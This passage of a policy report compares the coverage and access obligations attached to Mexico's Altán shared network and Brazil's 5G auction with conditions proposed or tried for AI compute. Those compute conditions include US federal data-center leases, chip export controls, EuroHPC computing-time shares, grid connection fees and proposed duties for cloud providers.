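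The federal government acquired a majority of Altán Redes in 2022, which worried some specialists. BNamericas' *Mexico's majority acquisition of Altán Redes worries experts* cites one who said the money should go to other ways of reducing the digital divide. The IFT had already postponed the coverage deadlines that February. In June a contract amendment doubled Altán's term to 40 years. The original contract had allowed a 20-year renewal, but the amendment guaranteed those years without letting other companies bid for them.

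In January 2025 the IFT allowed the state electricity company, CFE, to take a 23 percent interest in Altán. CFE builds cell sites for Altán in return for a share of revenue, and a CFE subsidiary sells nonprofit mobile service to the public. The IFT required CFE to give up its own commercial wholesale license, and required both companies to operate independently, avoid sharing information in ways that could lead to discrimination, and treat all buyers equally (IFT, 2025). The 2013 reform had tried to keep the network neutral by separating it from retailers. Now that a retailer's parent company is one of the owners, neutrality depends more on rules of conduct, which are harder to check.

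### More customers, less coverage

Altán's sales have since recovered. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in 3,328 million pesos, 17.8 percent more than a year earlier and nearly three times the figure for late 2022 (Gutiérrez, 2026, *Bait aumenta los ingresos de Altán*). More than 150 virtual operators used the network by August 2026, up from about 100 in 2021. Jorge Bravo, a telecommunications specialist, cautioned that higher sales do not make the company profitable.

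Virtual operators had about 24 million lines in July 2026, close to 16 percent of the market and slightly more than AT&T, according to TeleSemana's *Los MVNO también entran en la era de la consolidación* (2026). Other estimates of their share range from 12 to 19 percent. Most virtual operators use Altán's network, so the project has brought in new competitors, but it has done less to weaken Telcel, the largest carrier. Telcel still had 58.9 percent of active lines in June, according to BNamericas' *How mobile coverage varies across Mexico*. Walmart's Bait had 5.9 percent, between a third and a half of all virtual operators' lines.

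Altán's defenders can also cite its coverage of remote places, which by May 2020 included more than 20,000 with fewer than 250 people, according to Altán Redes' *Our coverage*. The Digital Regulation Platform described Altán's network as the only broadband network in many areas. Neither source counts the places that had no mobile service of any kind before Altán arrived, so it is unclear how many were served for the first time. About 52,000 localities, home to some 24 million people, still need work on their networks, according to TeleSemana.

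Altán's coverage has shrunk. *Altán busca en sus socios privados el dinero que le falta* (Gutiérrez, November 2026) reported that CFE lacked the money for new cell sites. Ramiro Tovar, an economist who studies the industry, warned that existing sites could also deteriorate. Altán therefore held its first tender for private companies to build and run sites. The companies pay for construction and equipment, and Altán pays them an inflation-adjusted monthly rent for ten years.

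Bait won a contract for about 100 sites, equal to 2 percent of the number CFE had at the end of 2025 (Gutiérrez 2026, *Bait ahora será proveedor de Altán*). Altán's largest retail customers could gain influence if they build much of the network, since they would prefer sites where they expect to sell the most phones. A hundred sites give Bait little control, but the arrangement fits poorly with the constitutional rule against retailers' influence.

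The rents spread the cost of expansion but do not remove it. El Economista's *Altán ampliará la Red Compartida con capital privado* (2026) put Altán's financial commitments in 2024 at about 33,000 million pesos, roughly two and a half years of revenue at the pace of late 2025. That year CFE was negotiating to buy the claims of about 119 creditors, some of whom would have had to accept losses of up to 90 percent. To meet its January 2028 target, Altán must add more than 20 percentage points to its 2022 coverage and make up the coverage it has lost since.

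### Brazil takes its price in construction

Brazil's regulator, Anatel, auctioned frequencies in four bands on November 4, 2021. It attached build-out obligations worth far more than the cash it collected. The amounts below, in Brazilian reais (R$), come from Anatel's *Edital 5G*.

| Licenses | Cash | Investment duties | Duties as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MHz, national (Winity) | R$1.4 billion | R$2.8 billion | 67 percent |
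| 3.5 GHz, national (Claro, Vivo and TIM) | R$1.35 billion | R$25.5 billion | 95 percent |
| 3.5 GHz, regional (several companies) | R$1.9 billion | R$7.5 billion | 80 percent |

The obligations across the whole auction included 5G service in the main town of every municipality. At least three companies had to serve each of the 1,174 municipalities with more than 30,000 people, and at least one had to serve each of the 4,396 smaller ones.

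Taking the price as build-out duties commits the money to networks, whereas cash could go to anything in the national budget. But the government must estimate what the duties cost. If it estimates that a set of rural sites will cost R$100 million and a company can build them for R$70 million, the company gains R$30 million unless rivals who know this bid up the cash price. Ofcom similarly overestimated the cost of O2's coverage obligation in 2013. The government also bears the risk that the company will fail before it builds what it owes.

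Winity's bid was 806 percent above the minimum, which implies a minimum of about R$155 million. The company offered about R$1.2 billion more than it had to and also took on duties to cover 1,012 stretches of road and 313 localities. Either the license was worth much more than the minimum suggested, the duties cost less to meet than Anatel thought, or Winity bid too much.

### Winity's deal with Vivo

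Winity, part of a group backed by the investment firm Patria, had no national network. It negotiated a deal with Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian brand and one of the three national carriers. Vivo would rent half of Winity's frequencies in 1,120 municipalities, about a fifth of the country's total. In return, Winity could use Vivo's network to serve the roads and localities it had promised to cover.

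In August 2023 three trade associations asked Anatel to reject an agreement between Telefónica and Winity (Convergencialatina, *Three entities asked Anatel to reject the agreement between Telefónica and Winity*, 2023). The deal would have let Telefónica, a large carrier, use frequencies that Winity, a newcomer, had bought. The competition authority nevertheless approved it without restrictions that September (CADE, 2023). In an earlier decision, quoted by Cenerva, the authority had said that the deal would help expand coverage in thinly populated areas.

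Anatel's board was divided. In October it approved the agreement between Vivo and Winity with "a large number of restrictions" (Convergencialatina, *Anatel approves agreement between Vivo and Winity with strong conditions*, 2023). Vivo then dropped the deal, and the companies blamed the conditions (TelcoTitans, *Brazil’s Vivo axes Winity network-sharing tie-up*). By December 26 Winity had asked to return the license (Convergencialatina, *Winity resigns spectrum in the 700 MHz Band*, 2023).

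Anatel accepted Winity's surrender of the spectrum and considered offering the frequencies to the losing bidders, Highline and Datora, at the prices they had bid in 2021. It also considered letting small operators use the band temporarily, according to Convergencialatina's *Highline and Datora could gain access to spectrum surrendered by Winity*. Regional companies that had bought 3.5 GHz licenses but had no 700 MHz spectrum would have had a 120-day head start.

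Anatel eventually chose to hold a new auction with different terms. It split the national license into five regional ones and gave priority to regional operators that already held 3.5 GHz licenses. Camarate explains in *Edital 700 MHz* that the spectrum's entire value above a small administrative charge must go into construction duties. A bidder can therefore no longer commit more than R$1 billion in cash that might have paid for towers. Anatel published the notice on April 8, 2026, and interested companies then attended a session for submitting proposals. Nobody kept Winity's frequencies without the duties, but by then the people along those roads had waited more than four years since the first sale.

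### What caused the two failures

In Mexico, the cost and timing of coverage probably did the most damage. Altán had to reach half the population within three years of receiving its license, including many tiny settlements where it could never recover its investment. Since then its revenue has nearly tripled while its coverage has fallen, which suggests the remote parts of the network cost more than wholesale customers will pay for them. Coverage has fallen partly because Altán also has to repay old debts with the same money.

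The access duty had a smaller effect. Because Altán could not sell to the public, it had to wait for virtual operators to find customers. The managers the state appointed in 2022 suggested lifting the ban on retail sales, and the established carriers objected, according to Convergencialatina's *Future of Red Compartida unknown* (2022). Retail sales might have brought in money sooner, but Altán would then have competed with its own wholesale customers and had a reason to disadvantage them. Its later growth came from wholesale customers, so the ban probably did more to delay its revenue than to limit it.

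Telcel's strength made the wait longer because it had the most customers but also its own network, so it had little need to buy from Altán. Altán had to rely on companies that were just starting out. The government had created the shared network because Telcel dominated the market, and that dominance also made it harder for the network to cover its costs.

Winity's problem was its business model, and the price it paid for the license made it worse. It evidently could not afford to meet its coverage obligations without using a large carrier's network and collecting rent from a large carrier, but it bought the license before securing either. The winner of the American D block would have faced a similar risk, because it would have had to negotiate essential terms after the auction. Brazil had only three national carriers, so Winity had few other potential partners when Vivo withdrew.

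Anatel's conditions may well have made the deal unprofitable, as the companies said, though both had an interest in blaming the regulator. Without the conditions, Anatel would have let one of the three largest carriers strengthen its position with a newcomer's spectrum. If Anatel had required bidders to show a signed network agreement before the auction, it would have discovered the conflict while it could still choose another buyer.

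## Conditions on AI compute: what has been proposed and tried

As of early December 2026, no government appears to auction or license AI computing capacity, or compute, the way governments license spectrum. Spectrum exists in nature and the state decides who may use it, whereas companies make chips and build data centers. A government can therefore set conditions on compute only when a company needs something else from it, such as land, permission to export chips, public money or a grid connection.

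Singapore comes closest to rationing computing capacity. It is short of land and electricity, so it uses competitive applications to choose which companies may add large data centers. In 2023 it picked four applicants to share about 80 megawatts. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard*, an opinion article, argues that data center licensing makes the country a template for compute permits. But the 2023 competition rationed electrical capacity and did not require the winners to share their chips with other companies.

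The United States has moved toward licensing AI models, which is different from licensing the computers that run them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system under a framework that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Federal land under the January 2025 order

President Joe Biden signed the most detailed set of conditions on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. His executive order, printed in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for data centers able to train the most advanced AI models. The timetable was very short:

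- by February 28, 2025, each department would identify at least three sites, if possible;
- by March 31, they would invite proposals, with 30 days to respond;
- by June 30, they would announce any winners;
- by January 1, 2026, the winners would start building;
- by December 31, 2027, they would run at full capacity.

The departments would choose among applicants on sixteen listed criteria, including financing, security and the effect on competition, rather than hold an auction. The lessee would pay fair market value for the land. Because there were no bids for the conditions to lower, their cost would have affected who applied.

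One condition resembled a wholesale obligation. A lessee had to develop plans to offer startups and small firms any computing capacity not dedicated to training advanced models or allocated under another provision. The terms had to be nondiscriminatory and make it easy for users to switch providers.

This duty was weaker than it sounds. It required a plan, and the lessee largely controlled how much capacity the plan would cover. If a company used 900 megawatts of a 1,000-megawatt campus for training, up to 100 would be left for others. It could then expand its training to fill the campus and owe startups nothing, without breaking any rule. Nondiscriminatory terms also don't limit the price, so a company could quote every startup the same unaffordable rate.

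The security conditions were stricter. Lessees had to follow federal standards for protecting equipment and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. They had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models for national security risks, and they had to report their investors. Lessees also had to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

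The order treated enforcement unevenly. It required the Defense Department to write rules with "appropriate penalties" for protecting computing hardware, and the Energy Department to impose substantively the same requirements. It described the construction dates only as a target, subject to other legal requirements, and its section on federal sites set no penalty for missing them. The access condition did not name anyone to check whether a startup received computing time. Before a company signed, the two secretaries could also leave out any term they judged inconsistent with national defense, national security or the public interest.

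President Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, 190 days after it was issued and five months before the first construction target. No company appears to have signed a lease on its terms, so there is no record of compliance. He revoked it in one sentence of a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), whereas the FCC has to go through a rulemaking to remove a license condition for every holder.

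The new order kept the offer of federal land but set no construction deadline and no duty to share computing capacity. It also promised qualifying projects faster permits and possible financial support. A project can qualify in several ways, for instance if its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending or if the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.

### What the later lease terms require

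The Energy Department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830*, issued in October 2025 for two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows what replaced the January conditions.

| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge lease requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Start by January 1, 2026; full capacity by the end of 2027 | A timeline "consistent with commercial best practices" |
| Access to computing | A plan to offer spare capacity to startups and small firms | None listed |
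| Testing of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None listed |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | Lessee arranges and pays for its supply |
| Foreign involvement | Lessee reports investors; government may exclude some | Majority American ownership; lessee reports changes; government may end the lease |
| End of the lease | Lessee pays to remove its facilities | Lessee restores the land and posts a bond |

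These requirements mainly protect the government's interests as a landlord. An applicant had to show that it would have all its financing by the time it signed. It could not sublet the site, transfer the lease or pledge the lease as collateral without written approval. When the lease ended, the government could keep the buildings without paying for them.

The construction requirement is harder to enforce because engineers could disagree about what commercial best practice allows when turbines or transformers arrive late. A fixed date would leave little room for dispute. The department's solicitation for land in Idaho was somewhat more specific, with one to two years for construction and at least ten for operation, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

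At Oak Ridge, the department left most grounds for termination to be set in the lease. The clearest exception was foreign influence. A lessee might have to report changes in its ownership, directors, debts and certain equipment, and the department could end the lease if it found a risk that the lessee could not sufficiently reduce. The lessee could not appeal that finding.

No one has tested these terms. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reports that the Department of Energy received proposals by its December 2025 deadline but turned them down for the time being. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing leases at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky.

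### Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River

Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, is the furthest along. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt data center campus there, partly on private land. By April 2026 a company called Pike County Portsmouth DC had leased about 189 acres of federal land for AI and cloud data centers, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026).

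SB Energy's public commitments are to build 10 gigawatts of new electricity generation and to help pay for removing contamination, according to the Department of Energy's announcement, *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The announcement mentions no computing time for startups, researchers or the government.

Officials broke ground on March 20, 2026. Four months later, workers were still demolishing old buildings and preparing the site, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. The first phase, 8 percent of the planned capacity, isn't expected to open until 2028. OpenAI had not yet signed its reported 20-year lease for the campus. In August the company announced plans to lease most of the campus, according to Forster (2026), *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center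 campus*.

At Paducah, the Department of Energy selected the investment company Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy to supply its power. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, so that the site can send surplus power to the regional grid. Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the power agreement. The department expects construction to finish in 2031.

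Neither project would have met the January 2025 timetable. The Portsmouth project broke ground eleven weeks after the target for starting construction, and the first phase will open after the target for full capacity. The companies might have moved faster under a deadline, and these campuses may be larger than the ones Biden's officials had in mind. But the timetable allowed only two years to build a data center and its power supply, so developers would probably have asked the departments for more time.

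Leasing land in stages could give the government a milder penalty than ending the lease. If a developer falls behind on the first phase, the government can withhold the land for the next one without shutting down a working data center. In July 2026, it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Whether the government could withhold land there depends on the terms of the lease, which the two sides were still negotiating.

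### Pike County's payments

Local officials near Portsmouth have put a price on part of the bargain. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms in November for public comment, before reaching a final agreement with SB Energy. Each data center building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and the company would make two kinds of payment instead:

- $120 million in installments, the last due in September 2029, whether or not any building is operating;
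- about $5.4 million a year for 15 years for each operating building.

The payments total $1.5 billion if all 17 planned buildings are built and about $526 million if only five are. The guaranteed part is 8 percent of the headline figure.

The annual payments are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a building exists and the electricity meter shows whether it is running. But they leave the county with much of the cost of delay. If all 17 buildings opened a year late, delaying each one's payments by a year, the county would lose about $58 million in present value at an 8 percent discount rate. A payment due on a fixed date for every planned building would shift that cost to the company.

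### Taking a federal site back

How strict a lease is depends on the government's ability to end it, and Latitude Media argues that this ability is unusually uncertain for data center leases. It compares them with offshore wind leases. Between March and July 2026, the Interior Department paid four groups of developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine lease areas. Seven states sued, arguing among other things that the law on offshore leases already contains a formula for compensating a company whose lease the government cancels.

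The Energy Department leases sites such as Portsmouth under part of the Atomic Energy Act and general property law, which have no such formula. Latitude Media concludes that a future administration hostile to data centers would face fewer obstacles. That conclusion is probably overstated, because a lease is a contract, and a company could sue if the government ended it on grounds the contract did not allow.

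For a construction deadline, the wording of the lease matters more than the missing formula. If the lease allows termination for lateness, the government can recover the land and offer it to someone else; otherwise, it may have to pay a late developer to leave. The wind developer Invenergy was paid for four leases, although it had already abandoned one of them.

The Energy Department can also agree to later dates, because it is both the landlord and the agency promoting the projects. FirstNet was in a similar position when it relaxed AT&T's milestones.

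### Chip exports

Export controls are the closest thing to a license on computing power itself. The Commerce Department decides whether American companies may ship advanced AI chips to many countries, and it can attach conditions on where the chips go and who uses them.

The US government's most ambitious attempt to set conditions on AI compute was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. One part of the rule would have let a large cloud company ship chips to many countries without a separate license for each data center, if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so there is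 no record of companies complying with these limits.

The government has also asked for money. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licenses. Critics pointed out that federal law forbids charging a fee for an export license application. In January 2026 the government turned to a 25 percent tariff on certain chips that passed through the United States on their way abroad. A Commerce Department rule that month required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

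These conditions differ in how easily the government can check them. Customs officers can collect a tariff at the border, and a laboratory can measure a chip's performance. Learning what a buyer does with the chip afterward is much harder. A customer in a restricted country can also rent time on a data center in another country instead of importing chips.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department tried to close an AI chip loophole with an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has answered public comments (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the controls apply to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and cover remote access as well as shipments. It also questions whether the department has the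 staff to enforce them.

Remote access will be harder to police because the data center's operator holds the records of who logged in. Unless inspectors can see those records, the government will depend on the operator's own account, as the FCC does when licensees certify their own construction. The department can fine a violator or cut off its exports, and losing future chips would hurt a growing cloud company more than most fines. It can also grant a license to anyone the rule restricts, so the strength of the controls depends on how freely it grants licenses.

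### Public computing in Europe

The European Union pays part of the cost of public supercomputers and in return receives a corresponding share of their computing time. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, allocates that share, and startups and small companies can apply for free computing time for innovation projects. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the program to AI gigafactories, much larger sites built with private partners, where public funders would receive computing time for their money.

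A share of computing time avoids some of the problems of a wholesale obligation. Nobody has to decide what capacity is spare or what price is fair, and EuroHPC can count the hours it receives. But EuroHPC still has to make sure its users get equally good chips and don't wait longer than the private partner's customers.

The public funder also shares the risk of delay. Suppose it pays 30 percent of the cost for 30 percent of the computing time, and the chips stay competitive for five years. If the builder buys the chips on schedule but opens a year late, the funder loses one of the five competitive years it paid for. Paying in installments as the builder reaches milestones would reduce the loss.

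### Paying to hold a place on the grid

Electric utilities also face a warehousing problem. A developer can request power for the same data center from several utilities and build only where it can connect earliest, so a utility may plan power lines for data centers that are never built.

Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere. The disclosure probably matters more than the fee, which is trivial for a project costing billions of dollars.

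In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator made it much more expensive for large new data centers to request power they don't use. The terms it approved apply to data centers served by AEP Ohio, which is also building transmission lines for the Portsmouth project. A data center must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it says it needs, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. A company that asks for 500 megawatts and uses 200 would pay for 425.

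Like an annual fee on spectrum, the charge applies whether or not the company builds. Only the regulator can change the terms, and it has to consider the other customers who would pay for unused lines.

The early evidence is encouraging. Requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 after the terms took effect. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, though some may have come from serious developers who moved to a state with easier terms. The drop also doesn't show that the remaining companies will build on time.

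### Proposals to regulate compute providers

Some scholars want duties that apply to all large providers, whether or not they need land or money from the government. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made the best-known case for such duties in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a few companies dominate advanced chips and cloud computing, and that cloud companies also develop or invest in AI models. A cloud company that does so can favor its own models over those of rivals that rent its computers.

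Their remedies come from the law governing railroads, telephones and other utilities. A nondiscrimination rule would require a cloud company to serve similar customers on similar terms. Structural separation would go further and bar the company from owning businesses that compete with its customers, which would remove its motive to discriminate. They also propose a public option, a government-run cloud service, as an alternative for researchers and small companies.

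Other proposals would require providers to monitor their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, suggests that cloud companies verify who their largest AI customers are, record their computing use and help the government enforce its rules. Microsoft, a large cloud company, proposed in *Governing AI* (2023) that the government license the most capable models and the data centers that run them.

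The access and security proposals conflict. A utility must normally serve anyone who pays, but a provider that screens for dangerous uses must be free to turn customers away. It could then refuse a competitor and call the refusal a security measure. The open-device rule's exception for technical standards had a similar weakness. A regulator could require written reasons and a quick appeal, but it would need enough expertise to tell a real risk from a pretext.

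Opponents can also argue that access duties discourage investment. A company that must share its data center with rivals bears all of the loss if demand falls short but keeps less of the profit if demand is strong. This argument is strongest for new capacity. It is weaker for a company that already rents most of its computers to outsiders, because a nondiscrimination rule would change the terms it offers more than the business it is in. The FCC argued in 2007 that competition made wholesale access unnecessary, but that argument is weaker for AI compute. Cloud companies do compete, but a startup that needs thousands of the newest chips at once has far fewer suppliers to choose from than one that needs to host a website.

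Discrimination would be hard to detect even under a clear rule. Two customers may pay the same hourly price while one gets newer chips, faster connections between chips, or an earlier place in the queue. Structural separation would remove much of the need to police this, but it would break up companies that now use cloud profits to pay for AI research.

A strict license for data centers could also protect the companies whose dominance Narechania and Sitaraman want to reduce, because the largest companies can most easily afford the lawyers, auditors and security staff it requires. Microsoft supports licensing, though its support doesn't make the idea wrong.
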